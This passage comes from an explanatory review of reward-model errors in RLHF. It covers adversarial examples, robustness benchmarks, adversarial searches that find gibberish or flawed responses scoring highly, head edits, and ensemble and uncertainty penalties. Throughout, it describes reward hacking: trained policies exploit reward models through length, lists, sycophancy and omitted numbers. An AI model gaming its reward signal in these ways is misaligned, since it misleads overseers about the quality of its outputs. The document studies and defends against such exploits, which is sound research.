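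To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show ten kinds of object, and altered each one slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class. They then relabelled it with that class. In one version they chose the target at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, say, became a "cat". They trained new networks on the relabelled pictures and tested them on normal photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

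| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result. A network that had learned what dogs look like would have called every dog a cat and scored close to zero. To get 43.7% right, the network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and the patterns it found there must also exist in normal photographs.

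This favours the semantic reading. If a network has learned a faint pattern that predicts "cat", and an attacker puts that pattern into a picture of a dog, the network is applying what it learned when it labels the picture "cat". Scores alone can't separate a defect from a different concept, but Ilyas and colleagues got past this problem by training a new network on the errors and checking whether it learned anything about ordinary cases.

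### Examples that are only bugs

Some errors don't teach a new network patterns that help it classify normal photographs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained from different starting weights. These fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these alterations and fixed targets. The new network classified 2.5% of normal photographs correctly, against 23.7% with standard alterations. It had learned the visible objects under their wrong names, and it scored 75.9% when marked by those names.

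So one network can have both kinds of error, and the method of search affects which kind turns up.

Nakkiran also produced a bug in data that seem to contain no fragile patterns. The pictures were nearly all black or nearly all white, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). The network was also robust after one pass through the data. But when Nakkiran kept training it until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its classification of almost every test picture. This is a good candidate for a structural error, since the network had learned the right rule before it memorised the wrong labels. Annotators also mislabel some comparisons, so a reward model trained for too long might develop a similar fault.

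In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that bugs exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They think Nakkiran's result supports their view. In their own experiments with five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by examples made for the original network. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend because they hardly transfer between networks, and networks learn almost nothing from them.

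Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a fragile feature is empty. For any robust feature, there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all the real data, such as "ears, except in these altered pictures". This has the same form as "good response or member of E". Engstrom and colleagues admit that their definition allows combinations of a useful feature and a useless one, but reply that such combinations can't explain the results. An attacker would flip only the useless part, so the ears would still go with the wrong label and the new network would fail on normal photographs.

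Eric Wallace objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the second network may just be copying the first, which had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but say this is their point. For example, if a mediocre network labels anything green a frog, a second network trained on those labels will learn that green means frog, and will classify many real frogs correctly because green does predict frogs. If the first network's errors had reflected only accidents, the second would have had nothing useful to copy.

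### Lens flares

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the choice between real patterns and noise leaves out artefacts, which carry information about the world but come partly from the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the sun was, but someone at the scene wouldn't have seen a row of bright discs. Buckner also describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees set off migraine auras. The auras happened nowhere else during the stay, so having one was a perfect sign of being in that forest, even though the aura wasn't a feature of the forest.

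A pattern could also arise from the way neural networks process pictures. It might predict "cat", pass the relabelling test and fool several networks without being a property of cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation that might fit this description. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

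Buckner suggests looking for the same pattern with very different methods, or intervening on it. For example, medication might stop the aura but wouldn't change the forest. The results still need interpreting, because whether something is an artefact can depend on what people want, as when the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares. Some patterns that people can't perceive may also be real, like the extra colours that many birds see.

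We can more easily say which patterns should affect a reward model's score, because its designers want the score to follow quality. If changing a pattern changes the score but not the quality, the pattern shouldn't count, wherever it came from. But this doesn't make the error a misunderstanding of quality, just as someone can know what a light is and still mistake a lens flare for a second light in the sky.

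### Changes that shouldn't matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tried 28 such interventions on ten reward models. The interventions altered comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test, in ways that should not change which response was better. Some changes were mild, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. Others were adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct Python code and "# good" after every line of the incorrect code.

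Accuracy fell substantially in large and small models, and in many cases it fell below chance, mostly under the more hostile changes. If a change merely confused a reward model, accuracy should fall no lower than about 50%, so a model that does worse than chance must be following some pattern.

In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, ranking accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A model that ranked solutions only by format would have fallen to about 5%, so something closer to correctness still determined most rankings, but format must have determined at least one in five. One could describe this as a slightly wrong concept of a correct answer, or as the right concept combined with a bias toward boxed answers.

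Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give each response and its paraphrase similar scores. On a set of conversations with subtle differences in quality, this cut the average loss of accuracy when the text was changed from 16.6 points to 8.7, and most of that improvement came on changes that weren't paraphrases. However, accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. If one remedy works for many errors, they probably have a common cause. That cause may not be a misunderstanding, because the extra training discourages large differences in score between similar texts, which would also help a scoring function that was just too sensitive.

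*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the problem statement hardly changes the scores reward models give to solutions, whereas changing the numbers or disrupting the reasoning changes them a lot. This held across several model designs, data sets and tasks. The reward models seem to measure whether a solution is internally consistent rather than whether it solves the given problem.

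That looks like a semantic error, and a short description covers it, as "opened a drawer" does for Robometer. There is an innocent explanation for part of it. Solutions often repeat the important facts, so a teacher could mark many of them without seeing the question. It would be harder to excuse a high score for a sound solution to a different problem. (Robometer's scores, by contrast, did depend on the instruction.)

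### Who wrote the answer

Reward models can also learn patterns from the way researchers collected the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small language model as a reward model 25 times, each time on the comparisons of a different sample of users. Every comparison was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five. They then calculated

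memorisation = average P(correct) when trained on the comparison − average P(correct) when not

where P(correct) is the probability the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. If this is 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, the score is 0.6. The reward models got the comparison right only by learning it as an exception to whatever they would otherwise have predicted.

The responses in one data set, PRISM, came from 21 language models. The reward models favoured the language models whose answers people usually liked, and had to memorise many cases where someone preferred an answer from a less popular model. They also predicted that long, compliant answers would win, and memorised exceptions where people preferred a one-word answer or a refusal.

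In the other data set, one language model wrote all the responses, so this shortcut wasn't available. Instead, the reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Those people didn't differ from the others in their English or topics, as far as Verhoeven and colleagues could tell. But nearly all of them had joined during a second round of recruitment, and the researchers think the reward models had memorised traces of that round.

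These patterns can't be accidents of a single seed, because they show up in averages over many training runs. Whether a popular model wrote a response predicts people's choices, much as cloudy weather predicted tanks. Still, the results are associations, and each estimate of how well the reward models did on an unseen comparison comes from only five runs. The results also come from ordinary responses, so a strong search might not exploit the same patterns.

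### Trying the same inputs on another reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did search for high-scoring inputs. They trained a language model to write responses that one reward model liked and another disliked, by maximising

r₁(y) − λ × r₂(y)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and λ sets how much the second one counts. They also required r₁ to be higher than the average for the starting policy's responses. In one experiment the two reward models had the same training data and differed only in the seed that set its order, while a much larger reward model stood in for true quality. On all 128 test prompts, the search found a response that the first reward model scored above average but that was almost two standard deviations or more below average in true quality.

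So a reward model can have serious errors that a retrained copy lacks. This is close to Nakkiran's result and has the same limitation. Because the search is for disagreements between the two models, it can't show how many errors they share.

This also complicates the results for larger reward models. Bukharin and colleagues attacked one from Skywork and two from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and found high scores for responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The attacks on Skywork's model transferred weakly to other models, and those on the Nemotron models didn't transfer to each other. But when they attacked the larger Nemotron model, they used the smaller one as r₂, so the search was already avoiding responses that fooled the smaller one. The failure of attacks on the smaller model to transfer to the larger one is better evidence, because those attacks used a different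 model as r₂. Zhang and colleagues optimised gibberish against each of the two Skywork models they studied, which shows that both can be fooled but not that the same strings fool both.

Other comparisons between reward models provide limited evidence about exploited errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models independently on the same data and had them score the same responses. The average variance was above 4, so scores typically differed from their mean by about two points. A two-point gap between two responses would be large, but the absolute level of each model's scores is arbitrary, so the ten models might still have ranked the responses identically. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), two reward models with different training data agreed fairly well on which prompts were difficult, with a rank correlation of 0.72. That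 comparison used ordinary samples, and two models can agree on those without sharing any of the errors that a search would find.

### What a shared error would show

If the same input fools several reward models, the errors probably share a cause, but that cause might be the training data, the language model they started from or the way such networks work in general. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far an input has to move before a classifier changes its answer. Different models had their boundaries in similar places, even in directions no attacker had chosen. Some transfer may therefore just reflect how alike the models are. People also share errors without sharing a wrong concept, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows.

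An error that doesn't transfer can still be semantic. Suppose half the seeds in the tank story produced networks that detected tanks, and the other half produced cloud detectors. A photo of a tank on a sunny day would fool only the cloud detectors. The seed would explain which networks made the error, but the error would still be semantic for those networks.

Transfer is therefore better evidence of where an error came from than of what kind it is. It is stronger evidence when a short description of the error also predicts new mistakes. By that standard, the preferences for length, popular writers and coherent solutions to no particular problem count as learned patterns. The wrong-drawer error does too, since RoboReward makes the same kind of mistake as Robometer. The preference for boxed answers probably does as well, though the evidence for it comes from a test set rather than from retraining.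 Nakkiran's non-transferring examples and black and white squares are the clearest accidents. The responses that fooled only one of Bukharin and colleagues' two seeds also look like accidents, but without a relabelling experiment it is hard to rule out that one seed learned a different rule.

It is still unclear whether the gibberish exploits an accident or a learned pattern. Its lack of any recognisable quality suggests an accident, but both Skywork models are vulnerable to it. A version of the relabelling experiment could help, in which researchers train a new reward model only on pairs where gibberish beats a good answer, then test it on ordinary comparisons. Anything visible in those pairs would teach the model to prefer nonsense, so if it still picked the better of two ordinary answers clearly more than half the time, the gibberish would have to contain patterns that also help predict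 what people like.

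## What internal evidence and repairs show

Researchers can also examine a reward model's internals, not only its scores. Under one proposal, an error is structural if the model's representation distinguishes good responses from ones that exploit the reward, but the reward head fails to use that distinction. The error is semantic if the representation lacks the distinction. In the comparison with the teacher and the faulty spreadsheet, the representation would be the teacher and the head would be the spreadsheet.

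### A good representation with a bad head

The reward head computes

r(x,y) = w · h(x,y)

where h(x,y) is the representation of prompt x and response y, w is the head's list of weights, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. (Many heads also add a constant, which makes no difference to comparisons.)

Suppose the representation contains just two numbers, one for correctness and one for polish, and the head gives each a weight of 1.

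| Response | Correctness | Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary bad answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exploiting answer | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The head ranks the two ordinary answers correctly but puts the exploiting answer above both. The representation contains enough information to avoid this mistake, because weights of 1 and 0 would rank the good answer first and the exploiting answer last.

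Real representations contain thousands of numbers, so it is easy to find such weights by accident. With d numbers, one can usually find weights that match any choice of preferred responses in d pairs, even a random one. Weights that correct a few hundred known exploits are therefore very weak evidence about a representation of 4,096 numbers, unless they also work on pairs that weren't used to choose them.

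### Editing the head

HARVE, a method Liu, Bo and colleagues published in June 2026, changes only the head of the reward model. To develop it, they collected 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. About two thirds concerned law, policy and compliance. For these, GPT-5-mini rewrote good answers to introduce a single flaw, such as an invented court case or an omitted "likely", while keeping the length and structure about the same. The rest came from an existing test of instruction following. Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs.

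For each reward model, HARVE takes the three or four kinds of professional flaw that fool it most, with about 20 training pairs of each. It keeps the pairs in which the flawed answer scores higher, subtracts the good answer's representation from the flawed one's, and averages the differences. This gives one direction for each kind of flaw. HARVE then reduces the head's weights along those directions. For a single direction v, scaled to length 1, the new weights are

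w′ = w − α(w · v)v

where α sets the strength of the edit.

In the two-number example, the flawed answer minus the good one is (−3, 4), so v is (−0.6, 0.8) and w · v is 0.2. With α = 1, the new weights are 1.12 and 0.84, and both answers score 4.2 because the direction no longer affects the score. The good answer scores higher only when α is greater than 1. At α = 1.25, the weights are 1.15 and 0.80, and the good answer scores 4.25 while the flawed one scores 4.00. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each reward model, and all eight values were between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited heads penalise the directions that the original heads rewarded.

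The table gives averages over the eight reward models, calculated from the results for each one.

| Test pairs | Average change in accuracy | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of flaw used for the edit | +24.0 points | 8 of 8 |
| All other kinds of flaw | +1.0 | 5 of 8 |
| Good answers to a different question | +5.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Polished answers with errors | −1.1 | 3 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, a separate test | +5.3 | 7 of 8 |

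The third and fourth rows are parts of the second. The paper's text gives 21.1 points for the first row and reports that the other kinds of flaw improved in all eight models. Fine-tuning on the same examples gained only about 7 points in the first row, but the run was short, used fewer than 1,000 pairs, and kept the head frozen.

The repair clearly works on new examples of the flaws it was fitted to. It helps only a little with other flaws, and mostly in models that had been bad at them. Two of the stronger models lost nearly 5 points on polished answers with errors. The RM-Bench gain is also less impressive than it looks, because one model gained 21 points while the others averaged 3, and because the researchers took RM-Bench into account when choosing α. One model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 32% to 64% on chat questions but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

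The edit seems to do more than reduce the weight on polish. Removing only a direction for length and polish made almost no difference on average. In the two-number example, the edit also raises the weight on correctness, because the exploiting answer is less correct as well as more polished.

HARVE's flawed answers were fluent, and nobody found them by searching for high scores, so the results don't show whether a different head would rank the gibberish correctly. Liu and colleagues also didn't train a policy against an edited reward model.

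An overlapping team did so a few months later. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edited the heads of five reward models to make them less sensitive to attributes such as length and confidence. They then trained two small language models against one of the edited reward models. The trained models gave shorter and less flattering answers than they did when trained against the original reward model, and another AI model rated the quality of those answers about the same or slightly better.

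The largest gain, 18 points, was on pairs where style conflicted with what people preferred, but it only raised accuracy from 33% to 51%, about what guessing would give. The edit removed a misleading preference, but on average there was little sign that the representation contained a better judgement. One of the five models did reach 70%.

This kind of repair doesn't work on some errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed directions from the representation, which is equivalent to editing the head when the head is linear. This reduced biases concerning length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. It didn't work for sycophancy. The researchers took questions on which a reward model already ranked the right answer first, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The five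 reward models then ranked the suggested answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases, including 31% for the Skywork model that the gibberish fooled. The linear edit couldn't reduce this without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right.

This result doesn't fit the proposal well. The reward model could identify the right answer when nobody suggested a wrong one, so its failure looks structural, but changing the head doesn't fix it. Perhaps the user's suggestion changes the representation before it reaches the head. The model could then make errors on questions it can otherwise answer correctly, even though the last layer isn't at fault.

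### Tracing the score back through the network

A language model builds its final representation by adding up the outputs of its components, so one can split the score into a contribution from each. If h₀ represents the input before the first layer and h₁ to hₖ are the components' outputs, then, leaving out the constant,

r = w · h₀ + w · h₁ + … + w · hₖ

Nadaf (2026) applied this in *reward-lens*, a software library released in April 2026, to two production reward models, ArmoRM and one from Skywork. In the Skywork model, the gap between preferred and rejected answers typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. Components in the last few layers nearly always contributed the most. These results might suggest that the preference forms just before the head.

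Nadaf then swapped each component's output between the preferred and the rejected answer and measured how much the score changed. If large contributions identified the important components, ranking them by contribution should have matched ranking them by the effect of the swap. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In one Skywork comparison, a component in the last layer contributed the most, 5.6 points, but swapping it had almost no effect, while swapping a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points.

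These swaps used only three pairs of answers per model, so the exact correlations don't mean much. The disagreement isn't very surprising, because everything later in the network depends on the first layer. But it means we can't find where an error began by looking at which component contributed most to the wrong score.

Researchers' names for directions can also mislead. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting examples. In the Skywork model, "confidence" and "hedging" both pointed towards higher scores, almost equally strongly, although they are nearly opposites. At least one of these directions must contain something besides what its name suggests. In the BiasReducer experiments, Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a direction for each attribute. Directions taken from the part of their tool that reconstructs representations gained only about half a point,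 while directions along which the representations varied with the attribute gained 6 to 16 points.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers can also repair a reward model with new examples. Bukharin and colleagues did this with the responses they found by comparing one reward model with another. Their method, Adv-RM, adds about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each labeled as worse than an ordinary response, and trains a new reward model from scratch. It then searches for failures in the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The method used about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

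Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. This is good evidence that the repair extends beyond the responses used to make it, because ordinary training can exploit weaknesses that the original search missed. But every added response was strange and lost its comparison, so the repaired model may have learned only to penalize strange text, without getting better at judging quality. Adding many more than 1,000 of these responses made the trained policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on examples that were too similar.

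REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, uses the reward model to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. To produce a good response with a low score, it chooses from a well-behaved language model's five most likely next tokens, picking one that lowers the score while keeping the text readable. To produce a bad response with a high score, it uses a language model trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. REFORM makes variants of 5% of the training pairs, keeps those that reverse the original ranking, and adds them to the training data with the correct labels.

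Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained reward models on responses that had been made wordier or had harmful words capitalised, repeated or misspelt. On average, the models lost less accuracy than they had before retraining, except when harmful words were capitalised. On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% in one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% in the other. With 512 test pairs in each data set, those drops could be due to chance.

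It is hard to say how far this repair generalises, because the tests weren't entirely new to the retrained models. The failures found with REFORM included misspelt, wordy and oddly capitalised responses. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their models are robust to every change.

They also trained the finished reward model further on only the failures they had found. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to chance. Fodor's test is whether the ordinary ranking would survive if the error disappeared. The ranking survived when they retrained from scratch on all the data, but not when they trained further on the failures. The test can therefore produce different results for the same model, depending on how one removes the error.

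Later attempts have been less encouraging than Adv-RM. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added about 15,000 pairs aimed at known exploits to roughly 30,000 original pairs. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set. A policy trained against it still improved at first on a separate measure and then got worse, while its reward kept rising.

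*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) studied rewards based on written marking criteria instead of a reward head. After the first repair, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) studied models that score steps of reasoning. Repair removed every exploit detected on a set of mathematics problems, but a new search could still raise some scores. The repaired model ranked answers better but gave less accurate probabilities.

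Errors that a single repair removes probably share a cause, as in the experiment with paraphrases. But a repair can also remove many errors by teaching the model a crude rule against strange text, or remove only a few because it used too few examples. In most of these experiments, repairs fixed few errors beyond those they targeted, which is a good reason to keep searching after a repair but weak evidence about what was wrong.

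### Does a successful repair show what was wrong?

The tank story is a counterexample to the proposal about heads and representations. Suppose the network that detects clouds also represents gun barrels, but its last layer ignores them. Someone could then retrain the last layer on some labelled photographs of tanks in sunshine so that the network detects tanks. The original error would count as structural under the proposal, but detecting clouds instead of tanks is clearly a semantic error.

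Real image classifiers also often rely on cues that merely accompany the right label. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a repair that keeps the representation and refits only the last layer, using a small set of examples in which the cues no longer predict the label. The rationale is that ordinary training already learns the important features well enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy for the groups where it was lowest, but that the classifier can still rely on misleading cues.

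The cloud detector's network contains enough information to separate tanks from forests, but that doesn't show that it had the concept of a tank and failed to express it. The photographs contain that information too, and nobody thinks a photograph has the concept of a tank. The person who supplied the labels chose that distinction from the many that the network represents. HARVE also depends on labels. If someone swapped the good and flawed answers in its training pairs, the same procedure would push the head towards preferring invented court cases.

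With only 20 labeled pairs, HARVE improved accuracy on new examples of the same flaw, so the labels alone can't explain the improvement. The representation must already have grouped those examples in a useful way, though the person who supplied the labels decided which group was bad.

A related problem affects probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's representation. A probe can be accurate even if later layers never use the property, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by removing features from language models. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output reversed the output much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

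Information that probes fail to read can also affect a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and found places in the middle layers where a swap changed the answer although probes could recover little about the count. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment on language models in which vectors steered the output in 5 of 72 cases where three methods had failed to read the answer. So if a probe fails to find a distinction, the network may still have it, and we can't conclude that the error is semantic.

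Reward heads avoid part of this difficulty because we can calculate exactly how much the head uses a direction v, as w · v. But the proposal depends on a distinction that the head doesn't use properly, and we still have to decide whether such a distinction counts as the model's understanding of the goal.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the change had to be made in that place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best edits at randomly chosen places could be as effective as retraining a whole language model. A repair can even improve a model's scores without changing the model itself. For example, moving objects back and re-rendering the video improved Robometer's scores but left its weights unchanged.

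The best evidence for a structural error comes from an edit that used no correctness labels. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise answers that begin with "I'm not entirely sure". They built a direction from pairs that gave the same answer with and without the hedge, and removed it. After the edit, a reward model still preferred the direct version on questions it had ranked correctly, but now preferred the hedged version on those it had ranked wrongly. The direction contained information about wording, not correctness, so the new pattern must have come from something the reward model already represented. The researchers still had to decide that the penalty for hedging was a fault, but they didn't have to specify when hedging was appropriate.

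## Whether reward models can tell where they are unreliable

Developers can only repair errors that somebody has found. If a reward model could flag the scores it is likely to get wrong, developers could discount those scores during a search, even for inputs no tester has seen. An ordinary reward head outputs a single number, with no estimate of its reliability. Some researchers therefore train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Others measure how far an input's representation lies from those of familiar inputs.

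### Subtracting a penalty

Several reward models trained for the same task form an ensemble. Suppose an ensemble gives a good answer an average score of 5 with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5, and an exploiting answer an average of 9 with a spread of 3. A search for the highest average picks the exploit. If developers subtract twice the spread, the scores become

good answer: 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4

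exploit: 9 − 2 × 3 = 3

and the good answer wins. But if all the reward models share the error, the spread for the exploit might be only 0.4. Its penalised score is then 9 − 0.8 = 8.2, and it wins easily. A bigger penalty would make things worse, because the reward models now disagree more about the good answer than about the exploit.

The spread also has to measure real disagreement rather than the arbitrary level of each reward model's scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

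### Five reward models instead of one

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

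In best-of-n search with up to 12,500 candidates, using the lowest score or the variance penalty prevented true quality from falling. The plain average didn't prevent this when the labels were noisy. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty only reduced the eventual fall in quality. Preventing it also took a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the benefit of training.

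Eisenstein and colleagues made their ensembles more diverse by pretraining five language models from scratch with different seeds and turning each into five reward models, which gave them 25 for every task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. In best-of-n search on a summarisation task, the output beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs.

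Even the more diverse ensembles didn't prevent some exploits. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half the policy's answers were lists. Summaries roughly doubled in length. Policies trained for factual consistency left out numbers, which avoids the risk of getting them wrong.

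Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to errors that every reward model in the ensemble shares. The evidence on lists is a bit weaker, since only three of the five models, used alone, raised the share of outputs formatted as lists to about half, as the ensemble did. That ensemble simply averaged its members' scores, so penalizing disagreement might have helped.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three reward heads on one shared network gave about the same true quality as three separate reward models. Sharing the network saves a lot of computing, but the heads can't disagree about a distinction that their shared representation lacks.

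### Why agreement can persist far from the data

The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, where the data are consistent with several answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

For example, suppose every member of the ensemble has learned that 100 extra words add about one point, but their estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. For 1,000 extra words, the average score rises by 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so subtracting twice the standard deviation still leaves a gain of 8. For 10,000 extra words, the gain is 80. The members disagree more as answers get longer, but the average score grows ten times as fast as the standard deviation, so longer answers always score higher even after the penalty.

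Disagreement among the members of a reward model ensemble is better at detecting errors specific to one training run than errors that every member learned from the shared data. It is therefore least useful for many of the errors that look semantic. A low spread in the members' scores could mean that they have all learned the target concept, or that they have all learned "longer is better".

### Distance from familiar responses

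Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a representation S. If X is the text and Y is the annotators' choice, training tries to maximise

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and β here sets the strength of the compression. The first term favours keeping whatever predicts the choice, and the second penalises keeping anything else about the text.

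They then measure how far a response's representation s lies from those of the starting policy's responses:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ is the average of the familiar representations and Σ describes how they vary. D is called the Mahalanobis distance, and a given shift makes it larger in directions where familiar responses vary less. If one number in the representation normally varies by 1 and another, independently, by 0.1, a shift of 1 gives a distance of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. During reinforcement learning, Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of D from the reward.

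The method was tested on four language models, with GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts, Llama 2 7B trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty beat the version trained with a variance-penalised ensemble in 50.3% of comparisons and lost in 15.9%. Most of that advantage seems to come from InfoRM, because InfoRM with the penalty beat InfoRM alone in only 28.2% of comparisons and lost in 24.2%. The penalty helped more on harmlessness prompts, with 39.2% wins and 16.3% losses.

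GPT-4 also picked out exploiting responses by looking for known signs such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. These responses consistently lay far from the familiar ones in InfoRM's representation. In an ordinary reward model's representation, however, unusual responses weren't reliably exploits, so exploits don't lie far from familiar inputs in every representation. The result also covers only the kinds of exploit that GPT-4 had instructions to find. Compression could hide an exploit by discarding the feature that makes it unusual, much as the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks couldn't pick out dogs.

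A simpler detector would be no help against a search for high scores. LeVine and colleagues calculate

−log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

from the scores of two responses and treat low values as familiar. This distinguished translated summaries from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73. But raising either score lowers the result, so an optimiser that finds higher-scoring responses also makes them look more familiar. By this measure, the optimised gibberish would look more familiar than GPT-5's answers.

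### Trusting doubtful rewards less

Uncertainty can also reduce a reward's influence without a fixed amount being subtracted. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

μ / (1 + λ(a × σₘ + b × σₕ))

where μ is the average value predicted by an ensemble, σₘ is the ensemble's spread, σₕ is the spread of annotators' rewards, and λ, a and b are weights. In a simulated grid with three trap squares that gave attractive but misleading rewards, this cut visits to the traps from 4,289.5 with a standard method to 274 over the last 100 episodes.

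The experiment makes the problem easier than usual. Singha simulated three annotators and built one of them to give erratic rewards for the traps, so the uncertainty appeared exactly where the reward was wrong. On a smaller grid, discounting the reward by the ensemble's spread alone cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, and adding the annotators' spread brought them close to zero. Singha's argument assumes that errors are small wherever uncertainty is low, but the people who watched the robot claw hide an object from the camera could all have agreed, wrongly, that it was grasping the object.

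In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the reward model predict a range for the true reward, and give responses with wide ranges less influence on training. In their example, a model writes four responses to a request for a brief tip. A wordy response that exploits the reward model scores 20, and a good answer scores 8. The four scores average 9, so ordinary training, which compares each response with the group average, discourages the good answer.

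They set the width of the ranges using held-out labelled examples. If they aim for 90% coverage, the range for a new response contains its true reward at least 90% of the time, provided the new response is exchangeable with those examples (roughly, that it could equally well have been one of them). Optimisation breaks this condition. KL-penalised training raised E's share of responses to 55%. Ranges that missed the true reward for every response in E but contained it for 90% of the others would then be right only about 40% of the time.

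### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour before reinforcement learning is less safe than relying on an uncertainty estimate. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using three strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They then trained each version against the average score of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

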